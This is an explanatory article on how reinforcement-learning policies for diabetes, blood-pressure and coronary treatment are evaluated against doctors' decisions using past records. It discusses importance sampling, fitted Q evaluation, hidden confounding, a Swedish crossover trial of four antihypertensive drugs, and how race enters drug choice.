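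Doctors in Singapore also made no change at 51% of visits where HbA1c was above the 7% target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that some of these decisions reflect clinical inertia, a failure to intensify treatment when a patient needs it. They therefore measured how often each policy raised a dose or added a drug when HbA1c was above 7%.

| Source of glucose treatment decisions | Concordance with doctors | Treatment intensified when HbA1c was above 7% |
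|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40% |
| Conservative Q-learning, stronger penalty | 64% | 40% |
| Conservative Q-learning, weaker penalty | 51% | 58% |
| Conservative Q-learning, balanced training records | 41% | 76% |
| Double deep Q-network | 1.5% | 98% |

Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the records, which keeps the policy close to what doctors do. Weakening this penalty, or training on equal numbers of records for each type of treatment change, lets the policy differ more from doctors' choices, so agreement depends partly on settings that the programmer chooses. The version trained on balanced records agreed with doctors least among the conservative policies, but it had the best estimated outcomes when the researchers reweighted past records by importance sampling.

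Intensifying treatment more often isn't always better. At visits where very poor kidney function ruled out metformin, the double deep Q-network recommended adding it about 10% of the time, while doctors added it 0.4% of the time. Sun and colleagues note that older people and those with repeated hypoglycaemia may need a less strict target than 7%. A doctor who leaves an 85-year-old's treatment unchanged at 7.4% may be following guideline advice to set individual targets, even though this measure counts the visit as a failure to intensify.

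### Reviewing the disagreements

Concordance is still useful for finding gross errors. A policy that matched doctors at 1.5% of visits would need a very good explanation before anyone tried it on patients. But *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) describes two competing requirements: recommendations must be close enough to doctors' decisions to seem safe, yet different enough to improve care. In its pilot study, three intensive-care consultants assessed how far they agreed with a recommended dose and whether it was within the range they considered acceptable. This distinction matters because many disagreements are between two reasonable treatments.

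A more informative test is to focus on the cases where the policy and the doctor disagree. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, 12 general practitioners and 12 specialists reviewed patient records for which an AI model's recommendations departed from guidelines. Because of cost and side effects, some general practitioners doubted the value of replacing one newer type of diabetes drug with another, objections that an odds ratio would not have revealed.

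Reviewers may judge a prescription differently if they know it came from a computer. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a way to avoid this. Ten primary-care clinicians each reviewed 80 visits. For each visit, they saw diagnoses and orders from one of two models or from the care the patient received, without knowing which. They marked the items they disagreed with and listed anything missing.

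To test a blood-pressure policy, researchers could select visits where the policy and the doctor disagreed. Reviewers would see the patient's record up to that visit and both prescriptions, unlabelled and in random order. They would choose the better prescription and say whether either was unsafe, without knowing what happened to the patient afterwards. The sample should include enough people with earlier side effects or a poor response to a drug, because a policy based on broad patient groups is most likely to recommend the wrong treatment for them.

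Such a review would separate harmful disagreements from harmless ones better than concordance does. But reviewers may share the habits of the doctors they are judging and reject an unfamiliar treatment that works better. They also can't account for frailty or missed tablets if the record omits them, and their preferences don't show how many strokes a policy would prevent.

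## Estimating outcomes from past records: diabetes in New York and coronary disease in Alberta

When a policy and a doctor disagree, the records show what happened after the doctor's prescription but not what would have happened after the policy's. Off-policy evaluation estimates that missing outcome. Researchers in New York estimated it for people with diabetes from the outcomes of similar patients who had received the drugs the policy recommended. Researchers in Alberta gave extra weight to people with coronary disease whose doctors had chosen the treatment the policy recommended. Both teams reported that their policies would outperform doctors, but both estimates depend on assumptions that the records can't confirm.

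### Predicting outcomes from similar patients

Zheng, Ryzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Multimorbidity Management for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, used the records of 16,665 people who visited primary-care doctors at NYU Langone Health between 2009 and 2017. They trained separate policies for blood sugar, blood pressure and cardiovascular risk. They also trained a joint policy for all three, because many of these patients have several diseases and guidelines usually cover one at a time. The policies choose drug types and combinations, but not doses. Unlike the South Korean policy, they take into account the patient's recent prescriptions.

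The rewards depend on changes from one visit to the next. A fall in HbA1c or systolic pressure earns more if the patient started from a higher level. The third reward is the fall in the Framingham score, an estimate of cardiovascular risk, and the joint reward combines all three. A policy can keep earning rewards until HbA1c approaches 5.6% and systolic pressure approaches 120 mm Hg, and it is not penalised for hypoglycaemia or kidney damage. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller reward should include such harms. They also found that creatinine, a marker of kidney function, influenced the joint policy less than it influenced doctors.

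To test the policies, the researchers set aside 40% of the patients. Where policy and doctor agreed, they used the recorded outcome. Where the two disagreed, they found the most similar visits at which doctors had prescribed the recommended treatment and averaged the outcomes:

m(s, a) = (1/k) · Σ yⱼ

Here m(s, a) is the predicted outcome of treatment a for a patient in state s, the sum runs over the k most similar visits with that treatment, and yⱼ is the outcome after each. The predictions were about equally accurate for values of k from 8 to 10. This is a simple form of outcome modelling, in which the estimated value of a policy π is the average prediction for the treatments it recommends:

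V = (1/n) · Σ m(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))

The estimate is sound if patients who look alike in the records would do equally well on the same treatment, regardless of why doctors chose it. The table covers only visits where the policy and the doctor disagreed.

| Policy and share of visits with a disagreement | Outcome | Average: recorded → predicted | Above threshold: recorded → predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar, 13.9% | HbA1c (threshold 8%) | 8.09% → 7.80% | 42.5% → 34.8% |
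| Blood pressure, 17.1% | Systolic pressure (threshold 140 mm Hg) | 132.35 → 131.77 | 26.6% → 16.1% |
| Cardiovascular risk, 1.6% | Framingham score (threshold 20%) | 17.2% → 13.7% | 31.6% → 25.1% |
| Joint, 28.9% | HbA1c | 7.19% → 7.14% | 20.4% → 16.1% |
| Joint, 28.9% | Systolic pressure | 129.58 → 129.40 | 20.5% → 9.6% |
| Joint, 28.9% | Framingham score | 25.6% → 21.9% | 54.8% → 47.3% |

The joint policy lowers average systolic pressure by only 0.18 mm Hg, yet it appears to halve the share of visits above 140. Most of this apparent improvement probably arises because each prediction averages eight to ten similar patients. One patient may have a reading of 160, but the average for the group is rarely that high. For the blood-pressure policy, the published standard errors imply that predicted pressures had a standard deviation of about 8.5 mm Hg, compared with 16 for recorded ones. If the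 predictions followed a bell curve with this narrower spread and the same average as under the doctors, about 18% would exceed 140. Most of the fall from 26.6% to 16.1% would therefore appear even if the policy had no effect.

A fairer comparison would use predicted outcomes for both the policy's recommendations and the doctors' prescriptions. Zheng and colleagues had already predicted outcomes for the doctors' prescriptions to check their method, and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with recorded outcomes. But these correlations are weak evidence that the method predicts treatment effects accurately. A patient's next HbA1c is usually close to the current one, so a model with no treatment data could also produce high correlations.

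The fall in cardiovascular risk seems even less likely to be an effect of treatment. Among smokers, the joint policy lowers the predicted Framingham score by 10.4 percentage points, although systolic pressure falls by only 0.5 mm Hg and cholesterol hardly changes. The score also depends on smoking and age, so it probably fell because the similar patients included non-smokers. Predicted risk falls by 5.7 points in people over 60 and rises by 2.0 points in younger people, which would happen if the matched patients tended to be closer to middle age than the people they were matched to. The score is also higher for someone taking blood-pressure drugs than for someone with the same blood pressure who takes none. The learned policies tended to prescribe fewer drugs, which could lower the score without making anyone healthier.

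Zheng and colleagues write that the benefits were consistent across subgroups, but their results for the blood-pressure policy don't support this.

| Group | Visits with a disagreement | Predicted change in systolic pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8,108 | −1.13 mm Hg |
| Women | 12,143 | −0.22 mm Hg |
| Over 60 | 16,151 | −0.90 mm Hg |
| 60 or under | 4,100 | +0.68 mm Hg |
| White | 11,925 | −0.87 mm Hg |
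| Black | 6,536 | −0.93 mm Hg |
| Other race | 1,790 | +2.62 mm Hg |

The predicted increases, like the gains, may be artificial. For people in the "other race" group, the similar patients' average blood pressure was 132.4, close to the overall average, which suggests that many of those similar patients came from other groups. The small standard errors don't rule this out, because they were calculated as if the predictions were measurements.

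The method also predicts only the reading at the next visit after a single changed prescription. It does not estimate the result of following the policy for years, even though long-term planning is the main reason for using reinforcement learning here.

### Giving more weight to patients who match the policy

Importance sampling uses recorded outcomes instead of predictions. Suppose doctors intensify treatment at 20% of visits and a new policy always does. Over two visits, 4% of patients (0.2 × 0.2), or 40 out of 1,000, receive the treatment the policy would have given them. Each of these 40 gets a weight of 25 to represent 25 patients, and the other 960 get a weight of zero.

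In general, a patient's weight is the product, over all visits, of the policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it:

wᵢ = ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

where b is the behaviour policy. If Gᵢ is the patient's total discounted reward, the estimated value is

V = (1/n) · Σ wᵢGᵢ

Like offline learning, this method requires records that cover the recommended treatments and have no hidden confounding. It also requires the correct probabilities of the doctors' choices, which researchers usually have to estimate. Sun and colleagues used similar weights in Singapore, but only to compare visits where doctors agreed with the policy with visits where they didn't.

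If 30 of the 40 matching patients reach their blood-pressure target, the estimate is 25 × 30 / 1,000 = 75%. The number of matching patients varies by chance, however, and the estimate varies with it. Weighted importance sampling reduces this problem by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The table keeps the success rate at 75% and changes only the number of patients who match.

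| Matching patients | Reaching target | Importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 24 | 60% | 75% |
| 40 | 30 | 75% | 75% |
| 48 | 36 | 90% | 75% |
| 56 | 42 | 105% | 75% |

The weighted form can't produce an impossible result such as 105%. It relies on the same assumptions and is slightly biased in small samples, though the bias shrinks with more patients. It also can't make up for a lack of matching patients. If only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

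The effective sample size is a measure of how much information remains after weighting:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (40 × 25²) = 40. Unequal weights reduce it further. If one of ten patients has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only 1.2, because one patient almost determines the result.

This matters most for subgroups. Among 100 patients with kidney disease, about four would match the policy over two visits. If three of them reached the target, the estimate would be 75%, the same as for everyone, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%, compared with about 59% to 87% for 30 successes among 40 patients. If the policy's true success rate in the subgroup were only 55%, there would still be a 39% chance that at least three of the four patients reached the target, which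 would hide the poorer result.

Even more information is lost over a longer period. Over 12 visits, the chance of matching the policy every time is 0.2¹², or about one in 244 million, so almost certainly none of 1,000 patients would match. Even a national database couldn't have enough matching patients to evaluate this policy over 12 visits with these weights.

Rhee found an effective sample size of 0.21% in the South Korean stroke records, far below the 10% minimum he proposes. For all 44,894 patients, that would be about 94 patients. His model has only two decisions, but doctors rarely chose some of the treatments.

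### Stents, surgery or drugs in Alberta

In coronary disease, fatty deposits narrow the arteries that supply the heart. Doctors can widen an artery with a stent, route blood around the narrowing with bypass surgery, or treat the patient with drugs alone. Ghasemi, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) trained policies to choose among these options in *Personalized decision making for coronary artery disease treatment using offline reinforcement learning*. The data came from APPROACH, an Alberta clinical registry that has operated since 1995. The group also describes the registry in the University of Calgary's *Leveraging Machine Learning to Enable Precision Coronary Artery Disease Patient Care*. The group's follow-up study covered more than 41,000 adults who had a diagnostic X-ray of their coronary arteries between 2009 and 2019, according to EMJ's *Reinforcement Learning Improves Coronary Artery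 Disease Decisions*.

Biondi-Zoccai, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing cardiovascular care through actionable AI innovation*, describe the method as a tabular form of conservative Q-learning, which assigns patients to a limited number of states. They think staying close to doctors' past decisions can help avoid unfamiliar or overly aggressive treatment and help doctors trust the policy. It also makes evaluation easier, because more patients in the records will have received the treatment the policy recommends. Zhao cautions, however, that a conservative algorithm isn't necessarily clinically safe. It can stay close to what doctors did and still wrongly estimate the effect of a common treatment.

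Ghasemi and colleagues used weighted importance sampling and reported an improvement in expected reward of up to 32% over doctors' decisions. This doesn't mean 32% fewer heart attacks or deaths. The percentage also depends on where the reward scale starts. If doctors' decisions have a value of 0.50 and the policy's have a value of 0.66, the gain is 32%. If every patient received one extra point under either policy, the values would be 1.50 and 1.66, and the same 0.16 difference would be a gain of about 11%.

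The "up to" figure is likely to be too high because it is the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose five policies are exactly as good as doctors, and each has an independent estimate with a standard error of 10%. On average, the policy with the highest estimate will appear about 12% better than doctors. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing a policy on one set of patients and estimating its value on another.

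Stents and bypass operations are much rarer than drug changes, so the weights involve fewer visits and should be less extreme than in a long study of hypertension. But Rhee notes that Ghasemi and colleagues report no fitted Q evaluation, which could have provided a second estimate. Biondi-Zoccai and colleagues describe the advantage over doctors as largely hypothetical until researchers validate it externally, and call for randomised trials to measure deaths and cardiovascular events.

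Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing long term disease prevention with reinforcement learning*, used importance sampling to estimate the value of a policy that chooses cholesterol-lowering drugs. They trained it on 62,870 people in Hong Kong without cardiovascular disease and tested it on 454,361 others. The policy's estimated value was 93, compared with 68 for doctors, on a scale that mainly rewards patients for staying free of cardiovascular disease. In the training group, however, the policy would have started drugs in 48% of untreated patients, whereas doctors started them in 4%. Doctors therefore treated at most one in 12 of the people the policy would have treated, and fewer still may have received the drug it chose. Zhou and colleagues estimate a value of only 10 for never giving drugs, which is surprisingly low given that doctors left most untreated patients without one.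 The text of their preprint doesn't report an effective sample size, which would help judge these values. Cardiovascular risk was also 6% lower when doctors' decisions matched the policy, but this comparison has the same weakness as the concordance results from Singapore.

### Fitted Q evaluation and doubly robust estimates

Fitted Q evaluation doesn't need patients who matched the policy at every visit. It resembles Q-learning, but uses the next treatment that the policy would give instead of the one with the highest estimated value:

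Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

Researchers begin with a rough estimate of Q, calculate the right-hand side for every recorded visit, and fit a model to predict the results. They repeat this until the estimates converge. The value of the policy is the average of Q(s₀, π(s₀)), where s₀ is each patient's state at the first visit.

In the example with 12 visits, doctors intensified treatment for about 200 of the 1,000 patients at each visit. Fitted Q evaluation can learn from all these decisions and link them into a 12-visit estimate, but it assumes that the state includes everything from the past that matters. A patient whose treatment has already been intensified 11 times may respond differently from one whose treatment is being intensified for the first time, and the estimate will be wrong if the state doesn't distinguish between them. The fitted model must also be flexible enough to represent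 the true values, and it needs enough data on each recommended treatment.

The Q-values from training tend to be too high, so reporting them is a poor substitute for this separate evaluation. In about 450 training runs on the stroke records, Rhee found that they were 5 to 131 times as large as the values from fitted Q evaluation.

A doubly robust estimate combines a model with importance weights. For a single decision with outcome yᵢ, it is

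V = (1/n) · Σ [ m(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) + wᵢ · (yᵢ − m(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The model predicts the outcome for every patient, and the weighted errors among matching patients then correct the prediction. These errors average zero if the model is right, even when the weights are wrong, and they correct the model's mistakes on average if the weights are right. The estimate therefore needs only the model or the weights to be accurate, as *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) notes in describing the method's development.

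We can treat the two visits in the earlier example as a single course of treatment. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of patients will reach the target if doctors intensify treatment both times. If 30 of 40 matching patients reach it, that is 2 more than the 28 the model predicts, so the correction is 25 × 2 / 1,000 = 5 percentage points and the final estimate is 75%. If 36 of 48 reach it, the estimate is 76%, compared with 90% from importance sampling alone. Using the model makes the estimate less sensitive to how many patients happen to match.

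For longer sequences, researchers can use fitted Q evaluation as the model. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of feeding critically ill patients, combines the two methods this way. But the combination doesn't solve the problem of 12 visits. When no patient's treatment matches the policy at every visit, there are no data to correct the later predictions, so the estimate depends mostly on the model.

Researchers have known about these problems for years. Gottesman and colleagues published guidance on evaluating healthcare policies in 2019, which Rhee summarises as a list of seven pitfalls, including choosing an unsuitable estimator and failing to examine confounding properly. Rhee's own checklist adds numerical limits, such as not relying on Q-values from training that are at least twice those from fitted Q evaluation. These limits come from his experience with one stroke registry and need testing elsewhere.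 *Beyond Prediction* (2025) still found that evaluation varied widely between studies and called for common standards.

### Hidden reasons for a treatment

In the most common disagreement over blood sugar in New York, doctors prescribed insulin alone and the policy recommended metformin. This happened at 1,167 visits. Zheng and colleagues predicted that HbA1c would be 1.22 percentage points lower on metformin. But doctors often prescribe insulin because metformin has stopped working well enough or the patient can't take it, so patients on metformin may have done better because their diabetes was easier to control. The HbA1c results and past prescriptions in the records capture some of this difference, but the records don't include everything a doctor knows.

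In the most common disagreement over blood pressure treatment, doctors prescribed ACE inhibitors and the policy recommended beta-blockers. The predicted advantage of the beta-blocker was 6.8 mm Hg. This is implausible as an average difference between two active drugs, since it exceeds the entire effect of one standard dose in Chen and Marrero's model.

Hidden confounding may also affect the results from Alberta. If surgeons avoid operating on people who are frail in ways that the registry doesn't record, surgery will appear more beneficial than it is. EMJ reports that the learned policies in the follow-up study recommended bypass surgery more often than doctors did, particularly when the algorithm was least conservative. This may reflect real benefit, but unrecorded frailty would also lead the policies to recommend surgery more often.

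Several estimators can agree and still all be wrong. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are robust and half are frail, but the records don't show which patients are which. Whether or not doctors intensify their treatment, 80% of the robust patients and 40% of the frail ones will reach their target. Doctors do so for 30% of the robust patients and 10% of the frail ones.

| | Robust | Frail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
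| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Treatment intensified | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Reached target after intensified treatment | 120 | 20 | 140 |

Intensifying treatment for everyone would leave 60% of patients at target, the same as now. But 70% of the patients whose treatment doctors intensified reached the target, so an outcome model would predict 70% for the new policy. Importance sampling would give each of the 200 patients a weight of 5 and also arrive at 70%. Weighted importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and a doubly robust estimate would give the same result, because none of these methods can distinguish robust patients from frail ones.

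A doubly robust estimator protects against an error in either the outcome model or the treatment probabilities, but only if the records contain the necessary information. If the records omit frailty, both are wrong in the same direction. Zhao describes agreement between estimators as a diagnostic check and says researchers still need to examine the assumptions the estimators share.

Sometimes the missing information is available during research but not in the clinic. A hospital database may include a detailed frailty assessment that a local practice never carries out. This problem is called runtime confounding. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) uses the full records to correct for confounding but restricts the policy to information that doctors will have when they use it. This would solve the problem in the example only if the research database included frailty.

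### How wrong could the estimate be?

When the records omit something important, researchers can calculate a range of possible values instead of a single one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that assume a limit on how much a hidden factor may change the odds of receiving a treatment at each visit. Allowing a larger change widens the range.

In the example, doctors intensify treatment for 20% of patients, so the odds are 0.25. Suppose hidden factors could multiply or divide these odds by as much as 2.25. The lowest possible chance of intensified treatment would then be 10%, giving a weight of 10 instead of 5. To find the worst case, researchers assign this weight to the 60 treated patients who missed the target. The weights must still add up to 1,000, which leaves 400 for the 140 patients who reached it, so the lowest possible success rate is 40%.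 The same reasoning in the other direction gives the highest possible rate.

| Largest factor by which hidden information changes the odds | Possible success rate under the policy |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 70% |
| 1.2 | 65–74% |
| 1.5 | 58–78% |
| 2.25 | 40–83% |

The policy still appears better than the doctors' 60% with a factor of 1.2, but it may be no better with a factor of about 1.4 or more. The true factor in this example is 2.25, which gives a range that includes the true success rate of 60%. When the policy covers several visits, hidden variables can distort each decision, so the range may widen quickly.

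*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests using a policy only when the lower end of such a range exceeds a chosen threshold. That rule would reject the policy in the example if researchers allowed a factor of 1.5. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a narrow range as a sign that the estimate is trustworthy despite confounding. This holds only if the permitted factor is large enough to cover the actual confounding, since any range becomes narrow when researchers assume little hidden confounding.

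Researchers can't determine the right factor from the records, and *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes choosing it as an unresolved problem. A reasonable starting point is to leave out a known variable, such as kidney function, and measure how much the odds of treatment change. Doctors can then judge whether frailty or missed tablets might matter more. Reporting the factor at which a policy's advantage disappears would also let readers judge for themselves.

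Rhee reports a different measure, the E-value, which is meant to show how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The apparent gain in the stroke study had an E-value of 18.37, which looks very reassuring, but the gain disappeared when Rhee corrected the reward. A check for hidden confounding therefore can't replace a check of the reward. The E-value is also hard to interpret because Rhee's calculation divides the gain by its standard error. A larger study would therefore give a higher E-value even if the gain, the treatment effect and the hidden confounding were the same.

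### Estimates for smaller groups

Doctors' habits can make an evaluation less precise for some groups than for others of the same size. In the earlier example, doctors intensified treatment at 20% of visits in every group. If they did so at only 10% of visits for frail patients, one frail patient in 100, rather than four, would match the policy over two visits. That patient would have a weight of 100. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that differences in past treatment can affect what researchers can learn about each group, even when the same policy is best for all.

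Fitted Q evaluation and other models can still produce an estimate for frail patients by learning from other patients. This helps if both groups respond similarly to treatment. Otherwise, the estimate may be precise but wrong, because it relies on results from people for whom the treatment works better. Researchers should therefore report the effective sample size for each group, even if their main estimate comes from a model.

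*Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) proposes dividing past participants into subgroups and choosing an existing policy for each. The method forms the subgroups to maximise the estimated advantage of each subgroup's best available policy over past decisions. A new participant receives the policy for the subgroup that matches their initial state. This could help if patients who need different treatments also look different at the first visit. But searching for large advantages also favours groups with lucky results, especially small ones, so researchers need to test the chosen groups on new patients.

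The follow-up study in Alberta compared policies by sex and hospital. EMJ reports that women had lower expected rewards under doctors' decisions than men did. Expected reward also depends on age and illness before treatment, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean doctors treated women worse. Comparing the learned policies with doctors' decisions within each sex is more informative, and the learned policies consistently had higher estimated values for both women and men. Hidden confounding could still differ between the sexes, for example if surgeons judged frailty differently in women.

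Policies based on one hospital's decisions often performed differently at another. A policy adapted to a new group using 10% of that group's data had an estimated value close to that of a policy trained on all the data. Adapting policies could therefore reduce the data needed to develop them for smaller hospitals. Evaluating them would still require enough local patients who had received the recommended treatments.

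## Differences in response to four blood-pressure drugs

Even when researchers adapt a policy to a new hospital or group, people in that group may respond differently to the same drug. In *Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs*, Sundström, Lind and colleagues (2023) measured such differences in a Swedish trial in which each participant tried four drugs in turn. They estimated that giving each person their most effective drug would lower systolic pressure by an average of 4.4 mm Hg more than choosing a drug at random.

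### Four drugs and six treatment periods

The researchers randomised 280 people with a systolic pressure of 140–159 mm Hg and a low risk of cardiovascular events. They analysed 1,468 treatment periods from 270 of these participants, whose average age was 64. The drugs were lisinopril (an ACE inhibitor), candesartan (an ARB), amlodipine (a calcium channel blocker) and hydrochlorothiazide (a thiazide diuretic).

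Each participant took all four drugs in random order and repeated two of them. Each treatment period lasted about eight weeks, with a week of placebo before the next. At the end of each period, participants wore a monitor that recorded their daytime blood pressure. Neither participants nor staff knew which drug a participant was taking.

Repeating treatment periods lets researchers distinguish a patient's lasting response to a drug from random variation. The table shows systolic pressures for two invented patients who each take lisinopril and amlodipine twice.

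| Patient | Lisinopril, first time | Amlodipine, first time | Lisinopril, second time | Amlodipine, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 132 | 142 | 133 | 141 |
| B | 132 | 142 | 143 | 134 |

After one period on each drug, both patients seem to have blood pressure 10 mm Hg lower on lisinopril. The second comparison gives nearly the same difference for patient A but the opposite result for patient B. Stress, the season or ordinary fluctuation may explain B's first result.

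If δ is a patient's lasting difference between two drugs, the two measured differences are

D₁ = δ + e₁ and D₂ = δ + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are random errors. When the errors are independent, the covariance of D₁ and D₂ across patients equals the variance of δ. Patients' differences therefore tend to repeat only if some of them respond consistently better to one drug. The trial's statistical model applies this idea to all four drugs at once and allows for changes between periods.

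One person's blood pressure on the same drug can vary widely at random. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* (2018), which describes the plan for the trial, assumed a standard deviation of 12 mm Hg between periods. With that much variation, picking each person's lowest reading from four periods would suggest a gain of about 12 mm Hg over their average reading, even if the drugs worked identically. The estimate of 4.4 mm Hg is more credible because it comes from a model that separates out this variation.

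### Why an ordinary trial can't show this

In a parallel trial, each participant takes only one drug. Two drugs might each lower pressure by 9 mm Hg in everyone. Alternatively, drug A might lower it by 14 mm Hg in half of patients and by 4 in the rest, while drug B does the reverse. The average fall on each drug would be 9 mm Hg in both cases, but in the second, giving each patient the better drug would lower pressure by 14 mm Hg, 5 more than the average.

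The results would be slightly more spread out in the second case, with a standard deviation of 13 instead of 12 if random variation is as large as the Swedish researchers assumed. But the wider spread could also come from pressure fluctuating more from week to week on these drugs, and the trial's results couldn't show which explanation was right. A parallel trial can show that groups such as older and younger people respond differently, but not whether the same person would do better on another drug.

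### What the best drug adds

Lisinopril worked best on average at the doses used, and personalized treatment gained 3.1 mm Hg over giving everyone lisinopril, according to PACE-CME's *Substantial variation in SBP response to common antihypertensive drugs* (2023). The other 1.3 mm Hg of the 4.4 mm Hg gain doesn't require personalized treatment, because it comes from giving everyone lisinopril.

A gain of 3.1 mm Hg is still useful. *Blood pressure-lowering efficacy of antihypertensive drugs and their combinations* (2025) pooled 484 trials and found that one drug at a standard dose lowered blood pressure by an average of 8.7 mm Hg. Doubling the dose lowered it by another 1.5 mm Hg, and two drugs together lowered it by 14.9 mm Hg in total. Finding the best drug would therefore add about twice as much as doubling the dose, and about half as much as adding a second drug. If events fall with blood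 pressure at the rate Adler and colleagues found, a 3.1 mm Hg reduction would cut major cardiovascular events by about 6%, although the Swedish trial didn't measure events.

Sundström and colleagues ruled out large differences in how individual patients respond to lisinopril versus candesartan, and to amlodipine versus hydrochlorothiazide. The choice between a drug from the first pair and one from the second mattered much more.

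I.M. Matters (2023) lists imperfect adherence and the focus on single drugs among the trial's limitations. All the participants had stage 2 hypertension by the US definition, for which the 2025 guideline generally favours two drugs. A patient who takes one drug from each pair already takes the type that works better for them, so matching the drug to the patient probably matters most for people on a single drug.

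### How much treatment and which drug

The hypertension simulators give everyone the same response to a given dose, or calculate it from each patient's blood pressure. Their conclusions about how much treatment a group needs mostly still hold given the Swedish result, because variation around the average response makes little difference to the group's total benefit. In the earlier example, a fall of 9 mm Hg in everyone would prevent about 17.3% of events, compared with about 16.8% if half of patients had a fall of 14 mm Hg and half a fall of 4 mm Hg.

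*BP-Lowering Drugs Cut CV Events Even at Low Cardiovascular Risk* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that lowering blood pressure had about the same relative benefit whatever the patient's starting risk, which further supports this part of the models. A patient who responds weakly may still need more treatment than the simulator recommends, and a doctor would find this out by measuring their blood pressure.

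The Swedish trial contradicts the simulators' conclusions about which drug to give. Garcia and colleagues' policies favour ARBs because of a small average advantage in the model. In the trial, candesartan did slightly worse than lisinopril on average, and the differences between people were larger than such average differences between drugs. The trial also suggests a better way to build the set-valued policies described earlier. Choosing between an ACE inhibitor and an ARB makes little difference to a patient's blood pressure, but choosing between one of them and amlodipine could make a considerable difference.

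### Drug choice by ancestry

Doctors already use race or family origin as a rough predictor of drug response. The 2017 US guideline advised that first treatment for Black adults without heart failure or kidney disease include a thiazide or a calcium channel blocker. In Britain, NICE's guideline, as revised in 2023, recommends a calcium channel blocker first for people of Black African or African-Caribbean family origin who don't have type 2 diabetes. Others without type 2 diabetes start with an ACE inhibitor or an ARB if they are under 55, and with a calcium channel blocker if they are 55 or older. People with type 2 diabetes start with an ACE inhibitor or an ARB whatever their family origin.

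The evidence includes clinical outcomes as well as blood pressure. *Systematic review: antihypertensive drug therapy in patients of African and South Asian ethnicity* reports that in ALLHAT, a large US trial, patients of African ethnicity who started on the ACE inhibitor lisinopril had a 40% higher risk of stroke (confidence interval 17% to 68%) than those who started on the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also reports that in the AASK trial, treatment based on an ACE inhibitor gave better clinical outcomes in kidney disease. A rule based on ancestry alone would therefore lead to poor drug choices for some Black patients.

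More recent evidence comes from AIM-HY INFORM, a British crossover trial of amlodipine, lisinopril and chlorthalidone. Participants described themselves as white, Black or Asian (*Sample size re-estimation in crossover trials*). The trial's protocol, *A randomized controlled crossover trial evaluating differential responses to antihypertensive drugs*, criticised British guidelines for a "black versus white" approach that ignored South Asians, the country's largest ethnic minority. According to King's College London's *First UK study to confirm that ethnicity matters for hypertension treatment* (2025), the results confirmed that ethnicity is relevant to drug response. Each person took each drug only once, so the trial can compare groups but, unlike the Swedish trial, can't separate lasting personal differences from random variation.

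Differences within groups are much larger than the average difference between them. *Genome Wide Analysis Approach Suggests Chromosome 2 Locus to be Associated with Thiazide and Thiazide Like-Diuretics Blood Pressure Response* reports falls in systolic pressure on two diuretics in US patients.

| Drug | African Americans, average fall (standard deviation) | European Americans, average fall (standard deviation) |
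|---|---|---|
| Hydrochlorothiazide | 12.0 (9.7) | 8.5 (7.0) |
| Chlorthalidone | 15.1 (10.1) | 12.3 (9.1) |

If the responses follow bell curves, a randomly chosen European American's blood pressure would fall more on hydrochlorothiazide than a randomly chosen African American's 39% of the time. Group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variance in response. Because part of the spread is random, the two groups' lasting responses probably overlap less than these figures suggest.

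Ancestry also matters less when treatment starts with two drugs. Guidelines advise against combining an ACE inhibitor with an ARB, so any other pair from the four main types includes a thiazide or a calcium channel blocker. The 2017 US advice for Black patients is to include one of these, so they don't need a separate rule.

### Including or removing race

In the simulators, race can change a patient's estimated risk and therefore the amount of treatment, but it does not change the simulated response to each drug. A policy learned from records can reflect racial differences in drug response, in which case the effects of removing race depend on which patients are in the data.

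Suppose a thiazide lowers systolic pressure by 12 mm Hg in Black patients and 8.5 mm Hg in white patients, close to the hydrochlorothiazide averages given above. Suppose also that an ACE inhibitor lowers it by 8 mm Hg in Black patients and 10 mm Hg in white patients, though these two figures are assumed. The table shows which drug has the larger average effect when the program can't distinguish the two groups.

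| Share of Black patients in the data | Drug recommended for everyone | Average loss compared with each group's better drug |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Thiazide | 1.5 mm Hg for white patients |
| 3.3% | ACE inhibitor | 4 mm Hg for Black patients |

Including race avoids these average losses, but the program may then treat each patient as if they matched their group's average. The program also needs enough data on each group. Herzog, Ber and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Deep Neural Network-Based Model for First-Line Hypertension Management*, trained a drug-choice model on 16,917 Mayo Clinic patients, of whom 551 (3.3%) were Black. The model predicted more success with thiazides than with other single drugs for Black patients, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

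A program trained without the race variable could still partly infer race from postcode or language, both of which were among the 144 inputs to a Boston University model that also used race. The patients that model used as comparisons were 86% Black when it recommended mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists, which block the hormone aldosterone, and 83% white when it recommended beta-blockers. Such patterns are hard to interpret, and the researchers caution that race may stand in for social or environmental factors that the records omit.

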